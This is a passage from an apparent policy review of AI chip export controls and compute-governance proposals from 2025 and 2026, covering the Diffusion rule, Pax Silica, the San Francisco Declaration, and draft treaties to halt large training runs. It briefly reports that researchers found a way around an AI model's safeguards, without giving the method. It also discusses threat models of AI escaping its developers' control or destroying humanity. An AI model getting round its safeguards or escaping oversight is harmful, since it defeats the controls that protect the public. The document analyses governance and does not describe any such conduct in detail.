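China would get information instead. The partners would have to tell one another when a training run was due, how long it would last and how much compute it would use, and they could pass some of this to China. They could also share edited versions of their risk assessments and test results. With so many governments and companies involved, it would be hard to hide a second project of similar size or to plan a surprise attack. Belfield compares this to the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, and suggests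 a "new START for AI" as a subject for later work.

Belfield argues that a state that can't win the race has three choices: accept American dominance, make an agreement, or threaten force or other coercion. Information about training runs could make such threats less likely by reducing the fear of a sudden attack, but it would do less to reduce the fear of permanent inferiority. START was a bargain between two powers that both had the weapons, whereas China would be observing a project it couldn't join or match. It would probably ask for more, such as chips or a say in how the project used its models.

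## What governments did with chip access, 2025 and 2026

The proposals of 2023 and 2024 depend on the allies acting together, American policy holding steady long enough for other states to rely on it, and the suppliers wanting safety rules enough to trade chips for them. Governments made several large decisions about chips in 2025 and 2026, and most of them are evidence against at least one of these assumptions.

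### The Diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule on exports of AI chips to nearly every country. It is the closest any government has come to offering chips worldwide on stated conditions. The rule divided countries into three groups, according to the Carnegie Endowment article *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

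| Group | Members | Access to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | A small set of close US allies | Almost no restrictions |
| Middle | Most other states, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | About 1,700 H100s per company per year without a licence; up to 50,000 H100 equivalents per country from 2025 to 2027; more for data centre companies that met extra conditions |
| Arms-embargoed | China, Russia and others | None, as before |

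A government in the middle group could double its cap of 50,000 chips by signing an agreement with Washington. Even without one, 50,000 H100s in one well-connected cluster, running at 40% of full speed, could train a model the size of Grok 4 in about nine and a half months.

Companies that wanted to exceed the caps had to meet strict security standards and report extensively on their data centres, and American companies had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States. Even a cloud provider with trusted status could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country. The rule barred the largest data centres in much of the world, with a size limit that would rise each year. It also covered the weights of models trained on very large clusters. Companies could not store these weights in embargoed countries, and could send them only to firms based in the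 favoured group.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to supply chips to those willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations", according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The conditions Carnegie describes cover theft, smuggling and the location of chips. None requires developers to test models for dangerous capabilities or states to set up a regulator. Passing even the strictest AI law would not have entitled a country in the middle group to more chips, and favoured allies did not need an AI law to get them.

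The rule also gave countries in the middle group no way to move into the favoured one. Carnegie thought Washington should say openly that promotion was possible, but should not specify which reforms would earn it, to keep its bargaining power. A safety regime, by contrast, needs to specify its requirements so that states know how to meet them.

Most of the rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, mentions protests from industry and American partners and allies. India and Israel had complained about being left out of the favoured group.

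Governments objected to their place on the list even though the rule set no requirements for the middle group's AI laws, which is a bad sign for any plan that ranks states. Certification might cause less resentment, since a state could improve its position by passing an audit, but it would also require much more of states.

### What to put in its place

Carnegie considered four options. The US government could simplify the country groups, keep nearly all advanced chips in the United States, drop the rule without replacing it, or bargain with each country separately. Carnegie preferred the first, with Israel and the whole European Union in the favoured group and a larger allowance for India. It also proposed initially cutting the licence-free limit from 1,700 H100s to about 300, because a buyer could use several shell companies to collect large numbers of chips without a licence.

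Its objections to the other three options also apply to the safety proposals. If Washington withheld chips from its allies, Japan and the Netherlands might refuse further controls on chipmaking equipment or withdraw existing ones, and Chinese chipmakers could then catch up quickly. If it dropped most controls, data centres would move to countries with large subsidies and flexible regulation, much like the compute havens Belfield warned about. Separate bargains would need more officials than the government has. The Biden administration spent months helping to broker one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and never reached a broader agreement with the United Arab Emirates. An agency that had to judge dozens of national AI laws would probably also have too few officials.

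Carnegie wanted concessions from the Gulf states and India in return for chips, but AI regulation was not among them. The Gulf states would stop investing in China's AI and chip industries. India would lower trade barriers, buy American oil and gas instead of Russian, and crack down on chip smuggling.

CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (July 2025) leans further towards selling. CNAS recommends that the United States and its closest allies keep frontier training for themselves and supply smaller amounts of compute to partners around the world, which would crowd out Chinese technology. The priority partners are the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, India, Australia and Britain. For the Gulf states, CNAS recommends security measures and safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in AI compute. CNAS had earlier published designs for a chip registry and for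 governable chips, so it was familiar with stricter conditions. The paper's recommendations on standards and risk management serve its aim of American leadership.

### Chips for the Gulf

By then the administration had begun to bargain country by country. In May 2025 it announced AI partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. According to CNAS, the Emirati agreement includes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and for imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Diffusion rule's basic cap would have allowed the country a tenth of that number over three years. The Saudi deal involves more than $80 billion of AI investment in both directions, through agreements between companies. In July the two sides were still working out the details, including the security measures.

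Belfield's argument about compute havens implies that a supplier worried about AI accidents would hold back its chips until the Gulf states adopted safety rules. Washington offered the chips without waiting for such rules, and got investment and closer ties. The Gulf deals don't refute the prediction, because it covers only suppliers that regulate frontier AI themselves, but they show that it won't apply as long as the main supplier has no such regulation to protect.

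The two governments were still close a year later. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told the Emirati newspaper The National (2026) that they were working together in an "AI Acceleration Partnership".

### Selling to China again

In July 2025, the US government let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, equivalent chips and less advanced ones bound for China and Macau. The H200 is more powerful than the H20. It computes as fast as an H100 and has more memory.

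The Federal Register text sets several conditions. American customers come first, and the exports must not take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. A seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. Military users remain excluded, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that banned parties can't use the chips remotely.

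If Nvidia sold, for example, a million H200s in the United States, it could sell up to 500,000 to China. Running in one cluster at 40% of full speed, those chips could train a model the size of Grok 4 in about a month. The cap therefore protects America's lead in the number of chips, but it would not stop a Chinese developer from training a very large model.

This rule shows that the United States can sell advanced chips to its main rival on conditions, under existing law and without a treaty, which many critics of the safety proposals would have doubted. But none of the conditions concerns how Chinese laboratories test or secure their models. O'Keefe and others wanted to offer China chips in exchange for safety rules, and every chip China can buy without such rules weakens that offer. The United States can now bargain mainly with chips more advanced than the H200.

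Chinese officials would also have to believe that a deal would last. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its blacklist controls to affiliates of certain listed companies. In November it suspended that rule for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Although the suspension favoured China, it came within weeks of the rule, and the government can reinstate the restriction just as quickly.

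### Pax Silica

The State Department formed its own international group to secure the supply chains behind AI. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain signed the group's Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025. Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD had guest status, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates became the eighth and ninth signatories (Hudson Institute, 2026). By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank.

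Elcano counts the Netherlands among the founders of Pax Silica, but the country is missing from the list of first signatories. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reports that it joined in June 2026 with Germany, Greece and the EU. The text binds the Netherlands to very little, but the country, which has the strongest single hold on the supply chain, still signed about half a year after the first signatories.

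The declaration is attached to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). In it, the signatories use the verbs "encourage", "seek" and "believe". They intend to reduce excessive dependencies, act against dumping and overcapacity, and cooperate in enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technology. They also "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology, but the declaration doesn't define a trusted partner. It calls trustworthy AI systems essential but sets no standard for them, and it provides for no inspectors and no penalties for members that ignore it.

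In March 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this a complete reversal of the Diffusion rule, because it promised access without licensing requirements. Pax Silica has also done little so far to align the allies' export controls. The STRIDE bill in Congress, which addresses that alignment, suggests that American legislators still consider the work unfinished.

A second document is harder to reconcile with the safety proposals. At a summit in June 2026, 35 countries signed what the State Department calls the AI Opportunity Statement, which commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The US-led club is thus asking its wider circle of countries to favour light regulation, whereas the proposals of 2023 and 2024 would have required a club's members to regulate dangerous AI. The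 statement is symbolic, however, and a signatory could still pass a narrow law on catastrophic risks.

Pax Silica does support one of the assumptions, that a broad coalition is possible, at least when membership requires almost nothing. Within eight months, 25 signatories, including Gulf monarchies and the EU, accepted an American lead on AI supply chains. Investment has been slow. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* noted that the members had yet to announce clear and practical partnerships with private companies, and said the initiative needed some concrete investments by its first anniversary in December 2026.

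### Two models go offline

Two weeks before the June summit, the United States showed its partners how quickly it could withdraw access to AI. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), an article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to provide its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any "foreign person". The order covered people in allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

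The order followed a hurried 24 hours. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Anthropic said Lutnick's letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it sought limits on how its models could be used. Rasser reports that some would call the June order retaliation, but does not base the argument on that claim.

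The legal basis is also in dispute. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules that treat releasing technology to a foreigner as an export. But when someone abroad uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, as a Harvard Law Review analysis cited by Rasser points out. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June. O'Keefe had suggested that members could later extend chip controls to cloud computing and dangerous models, and this case suggests that they would need new laws to do so on a secure legal basis.

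The order came closer to the safety proposals than anything else Washington did in these two years, because it imposed an export control after a reported failure of a model's safeguards. Otherwise it was a warning, because Anthropic had no published standard showing what it had done wrong or what would end the ban, and allied users lost access along with everyone else. Dennis and colleagues had warned about dependence on the provider, but in this case the provider had no choice either. A state that had accepted cloud access as its reward for joining a safety regime could have lost its best models for 18 days even if it had broken no rule.

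The allies' response is hard to interpret. The order was still in force on 25 June, when the European Commission announced that it had signed the Pax Silica Declaration for the EU. The Commission said that joining would contribute to Europe's "tech sovereignty", and mentioned its recent package of measures on that subject, including a new Chips Act (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Europe's governments were working with the United States while preparing to depend on it less. They had probably decided to sign before 12 June, so the signature is weak evidence that the shutdown didn't trouble them.

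Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of frontier models, with graduated emergency powers and protection against capture by industry. Eventually, the United States and its allies would recognize each other's reviews. Mutual recognition would require each state to judge whether another's oversight is good enough, which is part of what Trager and colleagues proposed.

### Choosing between two groups

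Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals that advanced chips require, joined Pax Silica in June 2026. It then joined China's AI framework, and is the only country known to have joined both. In August, Reuters reported a draft American letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. In *Pax Silica*, an article on the technology site The Next Web, Stanciuc (2026) quotes the letter's main line, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The letter tells countries that they can't combine Pax Silica with the rival framework, but does not name China. It was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change. The State Department declined to comment on leaked documents.

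The threat has little legal force, since Pax Silica is non-binding and the wider group of 35 has agreed only to a shared vision. It would probably harm a safety regime more than that suggests. Trager and colleagues hoped that a small group could start certifying states while talks on a global agreement continued. But if joining a Chinese-led body disqualifies a country from the American one, the countries best placed to connect the two sides would first have to choose between them.

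Chinese official media make a similar complaint about the American side. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the United States and its partners of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security, and of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. China presents its own approach as cooperation. This appeals to countries that Washington has asked to choose, and China gives up little by offering it, because Chinese companies have few advanced chips to share. Kazakhstan's choice suggests that some states want whatever each side offers and see no need to pick. Neither group has made its benefits depend on how a member controls dangerous AI, which is the difficulty for the safety proposals.

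### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed a further text in San Francisco: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes a common framework for identifying what the members should protect. The framework covers sensitive technologies, whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. The State Department called the result "a working partnership with a common baseline".

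The declaration proposes five working groups, on innovation-friendly policy, adoption of AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. The security and resilience group could in principle take up dangerous models. As described, though, the declaration covers theft, sabotage and economic pressure by outsiders, but not accidents or AI that escapes its developers' control.

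The list of signatories matters more than the working groups, and it includes neither the EU nor any of its member states. Three days earlier, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) had reported European resistance to the plan. Of the five supplier states, the United States, Japan and South Korea signed, but the Netherlands and Taiwan did not. The allies may still cooperate on particular controls, as the Dutch have since 2023. But they did not all follow when Washington moved from a general statement to a somewhat closer partnership, and a treaty with inspections would require far more of them.

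One project resembles a first step towards a chip registry. In August the State Department invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a system that would verify sensitive cargo cryptographically and use AI to assess its risk, starting in Panama. Qualifying shipments would clear customs faster, giving shippers a reason to take part. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing showed estimated funding of $0, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). As of mid-November the outlet had not confirmed that anyone had won the contract. It also could not establish how much the US government had spent from a $250 million Pax Silica fund announced in March.

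### The rule on data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its next rule, which covers the renter in the earlier Malaysian example, on the same day as the San Francisco Declaration. Since 19 November 2026, a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed state, or to their subsidiaries.

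Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure used in the 2022 rule. This is about 750 H100s, counted across linked sites. At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is low enough to cover a lot of ordinary business use as well as frontier training. A data centre that already serves such customers above the threshold has 90 days to obtain a licence or face "future export restrictions".

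The licence requirement can also apply after a chip is sold, for example if an owner buys chips for permitted work and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold. A safety regime would need a similar legal form. A government could replace "headquartered in China" with "headquartered in a state without a safety certificate" and keep much of the rest. As written, the rule depends on where a company's parent is based, so a Chinese company can't avoid the requirement by running its models safely.

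A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers. The Bureau says the five countries present an elevated risk of diversion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the Bureau gives no country-by-country evidence. A government that wanted to get off the list would have to guess what to fix. Brazil's inclusion is a setback for the CNAS strategy, which had named the country one of six priority partners.

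The rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion rule, which the administration had stopped enforcing a year and a half earlier. It removed the system that set how many AI chips other countries could have. It also removed the separate export category for model weights, five months after the Commerce Department had used its general powers against Anthropic's models. But the Bureau kept the Diffusion rule's worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so Washington can still control chips made abroad, and that control no longer depends on a link to China.

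The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a rule from the Bureau that the Bureau didn't write. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, despite uneven progress, and that seems right for China. The terms for everyone else have been much less predictable. Between January 2025 and November 2026, a buyer in Malaysia faced a national cap that never took effect, then a promised replacement, then a licence requirement.

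Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and endorsed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November as an "aligned partner". Yet the rule announced that day listed it among five countries at risk of diverting chips, and two days later its government was reviewing the new controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Washington may have good reasons to worry about smuggling through Singapore. But if membership doesn't give a founding member reliable access to chips, a country outside the alliance has little reason to expect such access in return for adopting safety rules.

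## Proposals of 2025 and 2026 for a halt, a US–China deal or a new supplier group

Most of the 2023 and 2024 designs would supply chips to states that regulate AI well. Several later writers doubt that good regulation is enough, because nobody yet knows how to make the most powerful models safe. They would use control of the chip supply to stop everyone, including American companies, from training such models. One draft treaty also makes China a founding member instead of a possible later one. A 2026 plan for a new group of supplier states keeps the controls on China and has no safety purpose.

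### A pause button for large training runs

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a paper from June 2025, brings together the tools for a "Compute Pause Button". Governments could use it to stop anyone from training a model with more than a fixed amount of compute. The paper mentions 10^25 FLOP as a possible first ceiling, which is about one-fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

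The ceiling would have to fall as developers learned to get the same results from less compute. An expert panel could track this with broad tests of ability and lower the ceiling whenever a new model matched an older one's scores with less compute. The authors don't want to rely on tests for dangerous abilities, because these can miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

Some of the tools work on the chip itself. In one, borrowed from the flexHEG designers, a secure processor counts the operations used to produce each piece of a model during training and passes the count on with the piece. Adding up these counts, back to the random numbers that training started from, gives the total. A developer could still split a large run into smaller ones that each stay under the cap. Governments could also limit how many chips can exchange data quickly. But DeepMind researchers showed in early 2025 that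 developers can train large models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth they used to need, so the paper recommends such limits only alongside a count of total compute.

Other measures would extend the chip registry to the suppliers of chip factories. Inspectors would track lithography machines, photomasks, special gases and packaging equipment to catch anyone building a secret factory. Cloud companies would check who their customers are and what they plan to train. The paper cites banking as evidence that such duties can be enforced. In 2024 the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for failing to check its customers properly.

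The boldest measure is a production quota. Chipmaking states would agree on how many AI chips to make and divide the total among their manufacturers, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration limits the output of controlled drugs. A quota would slow the growth of computing power, but it couldn't enforce the ceiling by itself. Running at 40% of full speed, the chips Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025 could together perform 10^25 FLOP in less than three hours.

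Export controls would work like the Wassenaar Arrangement, with a common list and national licences. A new Global AI Oversight Council would set the technical thresholds, update the list, sort buyers into classes and decide how many chips each class could buy. Unlike Wassenaar, the regime would be binding, and inspectors would visit large buyers to check that the chips were still there.

The council could meet under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations. The paper counts China's absence from Wassenaar as a weakness, but a council under the G7 or the OECD would also exclude China, which belongs to neither. A UN body would include both China and Russia, and agreement would probably be slow.

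The paper sets no rule for which states may join. The first steps could be voluntary, such as a registry and identity checks by cloud companies, with a binding treaty later. Violators could face sanctions and lose export licences, firmware updates and access to chip design software. The paper concedes that governments don't want a pause and that much of the hardware doesn't exist, but says its aim is to describe what a pause would require.

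### A draft treaty led by Washington and Beijing

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the full text of a treaty for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and want to prevent artificial superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The text defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

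The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and any run above 10^23 FLOP that further trains an existing model. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site, and could use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. The limits are this low because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous.

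Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each member would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24, so the owner of a smaller cluster couldn't easily break the ban. A large data centre could stay where it is, under its present owner, with inspectors inside. Smaller clusters would move to shared buildings, and their owners would use them remotely. Members would give two weeks' notice before moving any chip and count a broken chip as working until inspectors had seen it destroyed.

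This is more intrusive than earlier plans. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements, and only this one requires owners to consolidate their chips. Scher and colleagues think inspectors need physical access for now, because chips that can reliably report on themselves probably need another two to five years of development.

Limits on training alone would soon fail. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no permission, would produce a model as capable as a banned run of 10^24 FLOP would today. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Member states would check compliance by interviewing researchers, placing auditors in some organisations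 and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, which makes such checks at least conceivable.

### Who runs the treaty and who can join

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the treaty. It would decide by consensus, so each country would have a veto. The council would appoint the head of the technical body, pay the budget and be able to amend the treaty without the other members' consent.

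Any state that accepted the rules could join, even if it was not an ally or a democracy, and it would not have to pass an audit first. In return, its companies could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, as long as the chips went to monitored sites. These terms are much better for China than those of either 2024 treaty. A Chinese company could buy Nvidia's newest chips, but it would use them mostly to run existing models, because large training runs would be illegal for everyone.

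The rule on chipmaking equipment is stricter, because a factory produces chips for many years and a state might build one and then leave the agreement. Both council members would have to approve every sale. TSMC would need China's agreement to buy a lithography machine from ASML, and SMIC would need America's. Each side's share of chip production would probably stay roughly the same, which favours the United States and its allies.

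But most of those allies would have no vote. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control production steps that the treaty depends on, but they would start outside the council. The draft allows the council to add states with "specific leverage over AI development", and these suppliers would have good reason to demand seats before signing. Taiwan couldn't simply sign the treaty, but it already accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

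### What happens to a state that refuses

Members would apply a presumption of denial to any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a non-member. Even ordinary processors would need authorisation if made at 28 nanometres or finer. A non-member could still rent monitored chips in a member state, though Scher and colleagues note that members could ban this too.

A country that stays out and already has 20,000 H100s could buy no more. But running at 40% of full speed, those chips could complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half, or train a model the size of Grok 4 in two years. The export ban limits how far such a country can go, but it can't enforce a ceiling this low.

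A country that refuses to join can also hold out longer under a halt than under the Secure Chips Agreement. Belfield expected suppliers to keep their leverage because a country with old chips soon falls behind. Under a halt, frontier AI stops advancing and chip design slows, so old chips stay useful until they wear out.

The treaty therefore goes beyond trade. Members would first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or if time were short, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate action as aggression. The treaty relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence against an armed attack, but many governments would deny that a training run is one.

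A state could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. This addresses O'Keefe's worry about a country that joins, collects chips and quits. A government determined to leave might still refuse to give anything up. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted years of sanctions to get nuclear weapons.

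### Checks on the two leaders

The treaty is weakest against cheating by the United States or China, the two council members. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the council's consensus, so either country could block a visit to its own territory. Each would still run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body learned, and inspectors would work continuously at declared sites. But if either country found that the other had a hidden data centre, the last resort would be to attack a nuclear power.

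Scher and colleagues believe both sides would lose a race to superintelligence, so a government that understood this would have little reason to cheat. Their design depends on leaders sharing this belief. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

They propose building up in stages, as one possible path. The two heads of state would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their governments would then set up secure communication channels, exchange yearly confidential reports on important AI systems and data centres, and give advance notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to check them only after these steps. Advanced chip production would meanwhile remain in a small group of countries. As in the 2024 treaties,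 the existing export controls would therefore come before the offer to China, even though China would help to found the final regime.

Critics may also fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse it, but think the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This reply will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely soon, because everyone else would be accepting certain surveillance for a speculative benefit.

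Waiting would make the treaty harder to enforce. Its methods are better at confirming that nobody is training a new model than at showing what existing models are doing. Scher and colleagues judged this acceptable in August 2025, since models then didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Once models can do a large share of AI research themselves, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them, which is more invasive and may not be possible.

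### Higher ceilings with licences

Other proposals for a global limit would leave most current development legal. In 2023 Andrea Miotti drafted a treaty centred on a worldwide ban on the largest training runs, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti and colleagues first published in October 2024, starts with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models and leaves building a stable international system to later phases. In 2025 Anthony Aguirre proposed caps and licences in the essay *Keep the Future Human*.

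The table gives the limits as Koopmanschap and Barten report them. The conversions into H100s are approximate.

| Proposal | Oversight starts at | Ban starts at | Speed that triggers oversight | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause Button | Not set | 10^25 FLOP | Not set | Not set |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | Not set |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP per second (100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP per second (10,000 H100s) |
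| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second (1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP per second (100,000 H100s) |

Under the last two plans, Grok 4 would have needed a licence but would have fallen below the level of total compute at which training is banned. The speed limits matter more than they may seem to. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years at the top speed that Miotti and colleagues allow, long enough for inspectors to notice and governments to react, but less than four months at the top speed that Aguirre allows.

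Scher and colleagues' reasoning is also the main objection to these higher ceilings. If nobody knows where the danger begins, a limit above every existing model might already be too high. The argument for higher ceilings is political, since governments would find it easier to license today's companies than to forbid what those companies already do.

A developer can get around a simple limit on training compute by training a small model on text written by a much larger one, which passes on some of the larger model's ability. Aguirre's counting rule, in the appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, closes this gap by including the computing behind a model's training data. If another AI produced the data, that AI's training counts too, back to the point where a person made a significant change. Suppose a company spends 10^24 FLOP on a small model but takes all of its training text from a model trained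 with 10^27. The small model's total would be just over 10^27 FLOP, so it would exceed the cap as well. It is difficult to prove where the text came from, particularly if the developer bought it or found it online.

In Aguirre's plan, chips could detect their location, connect only to approved chips, and stop after a licensed amount of training until someone renewed their permission. Koopmanschap and Barten find that both Aguirre's and Miotti's plans include registries and licences but not export controls on AI chips. The pressure on a state that refused to cooperate would therefore come mainly from whoever granted permission to use the chips. That would work only on chips with the necessary hardware, which a state with its own chip industry could leave out.

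Koopmanschap and Barten also cover a 2025 report on verification by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The report sets no compute limit and concentrates on methods that many kinds of agreement could use, including inspections of chip factories, a registry and checks on what chips compute. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals focused less on keeping new chips inside a regime or finding hidden ones than on monitoring chips already under control.

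### A supplier group aimed at China

The "CoCom 2.0" proposed in Just Security in 2026 has a much narrower scope. Its six members, led by the United States, would first align their controls on chipmaking equipment and later extend them to the rest of the supply chain. A state could join if it has an important part of that supply chain and shares the aim of restricting China, regardless of its AI laws.

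The plan offers allies trade benefits for joining. Taiwan has already agreed to put the foreign direct product rule into its own export regulations in return for better access to the American market. The rule would let Taiwan restrict exports of foreign-made goods produced with its technology, a power that the main allies have lacked.

Allies that refuse could face the MATCH Act, a bill that a House committee advanced in April 2026 alongside the STRIDE bill. The MATCH Act would give them 240 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would apply American law to their equipment exports. The Dutch government opposes the bill as an infringement of its sovereignty and fears Chinese retaliation.

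That fear has some basis. In April 2026, China adopted regulations that let it forbid companies operating there from obeying foreign laws that it considers unjustified in applying outside the country that made them. An American order could then force ASML to break either Chinese or American law. An article in Just Security argues that the problem would disappear if the Netherlands adopted the same controls under its own law, since the US would no longer need to apply its law abroad. This would remove China's legal argument, but China could still retaliate in other ways.

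The plan doesn't address AI safety. The group could still help a later safety regime, because China would need foreign chips for longer if it couldn't buy the machines to make its own. But China would have little reason to trust safety rules from a group founded to hold it back.

Chinese companies stockpiled older lithography machines and now use them to make more advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes. A new group could restrict further sales and perhaps spare parts, but these machines are already in China.

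### Slowing down at home or dealing with China first

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The letter started an argument about whether the United States should wait for China.

In their August 2026 post *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested that it might be better to start with domestic rules and extend them abroad later. They argued that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable secrets to steal. The group's longer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, puts international coordination before serious domestic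 regulation.

*America First*, a commentary on Substack, asks whether the United States could control the pace of AI progress alone. It argues that only one country can produce a frontier model, and that the case for a global deal depends on the fear that China would otherwise overtake the United States. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Copying would probably slow down, as Lifland and colleagues say, but Chinese companies could still do their own research. Domestic rules therefore look more useful as a first step than as a substitute for an agreement. They would also address Belfield's point that a supplier has no reason to demand rules from its customers until it has its own.

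The public may be readier for a slowdown than governments are. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an explainer on the forum LessWrong, cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. The post argues that a slowdown by one country alone wouldn't work, and describes ways for the two countries to check each other. But people who want slower development because of jobs or electricity prices won't necessarily support Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

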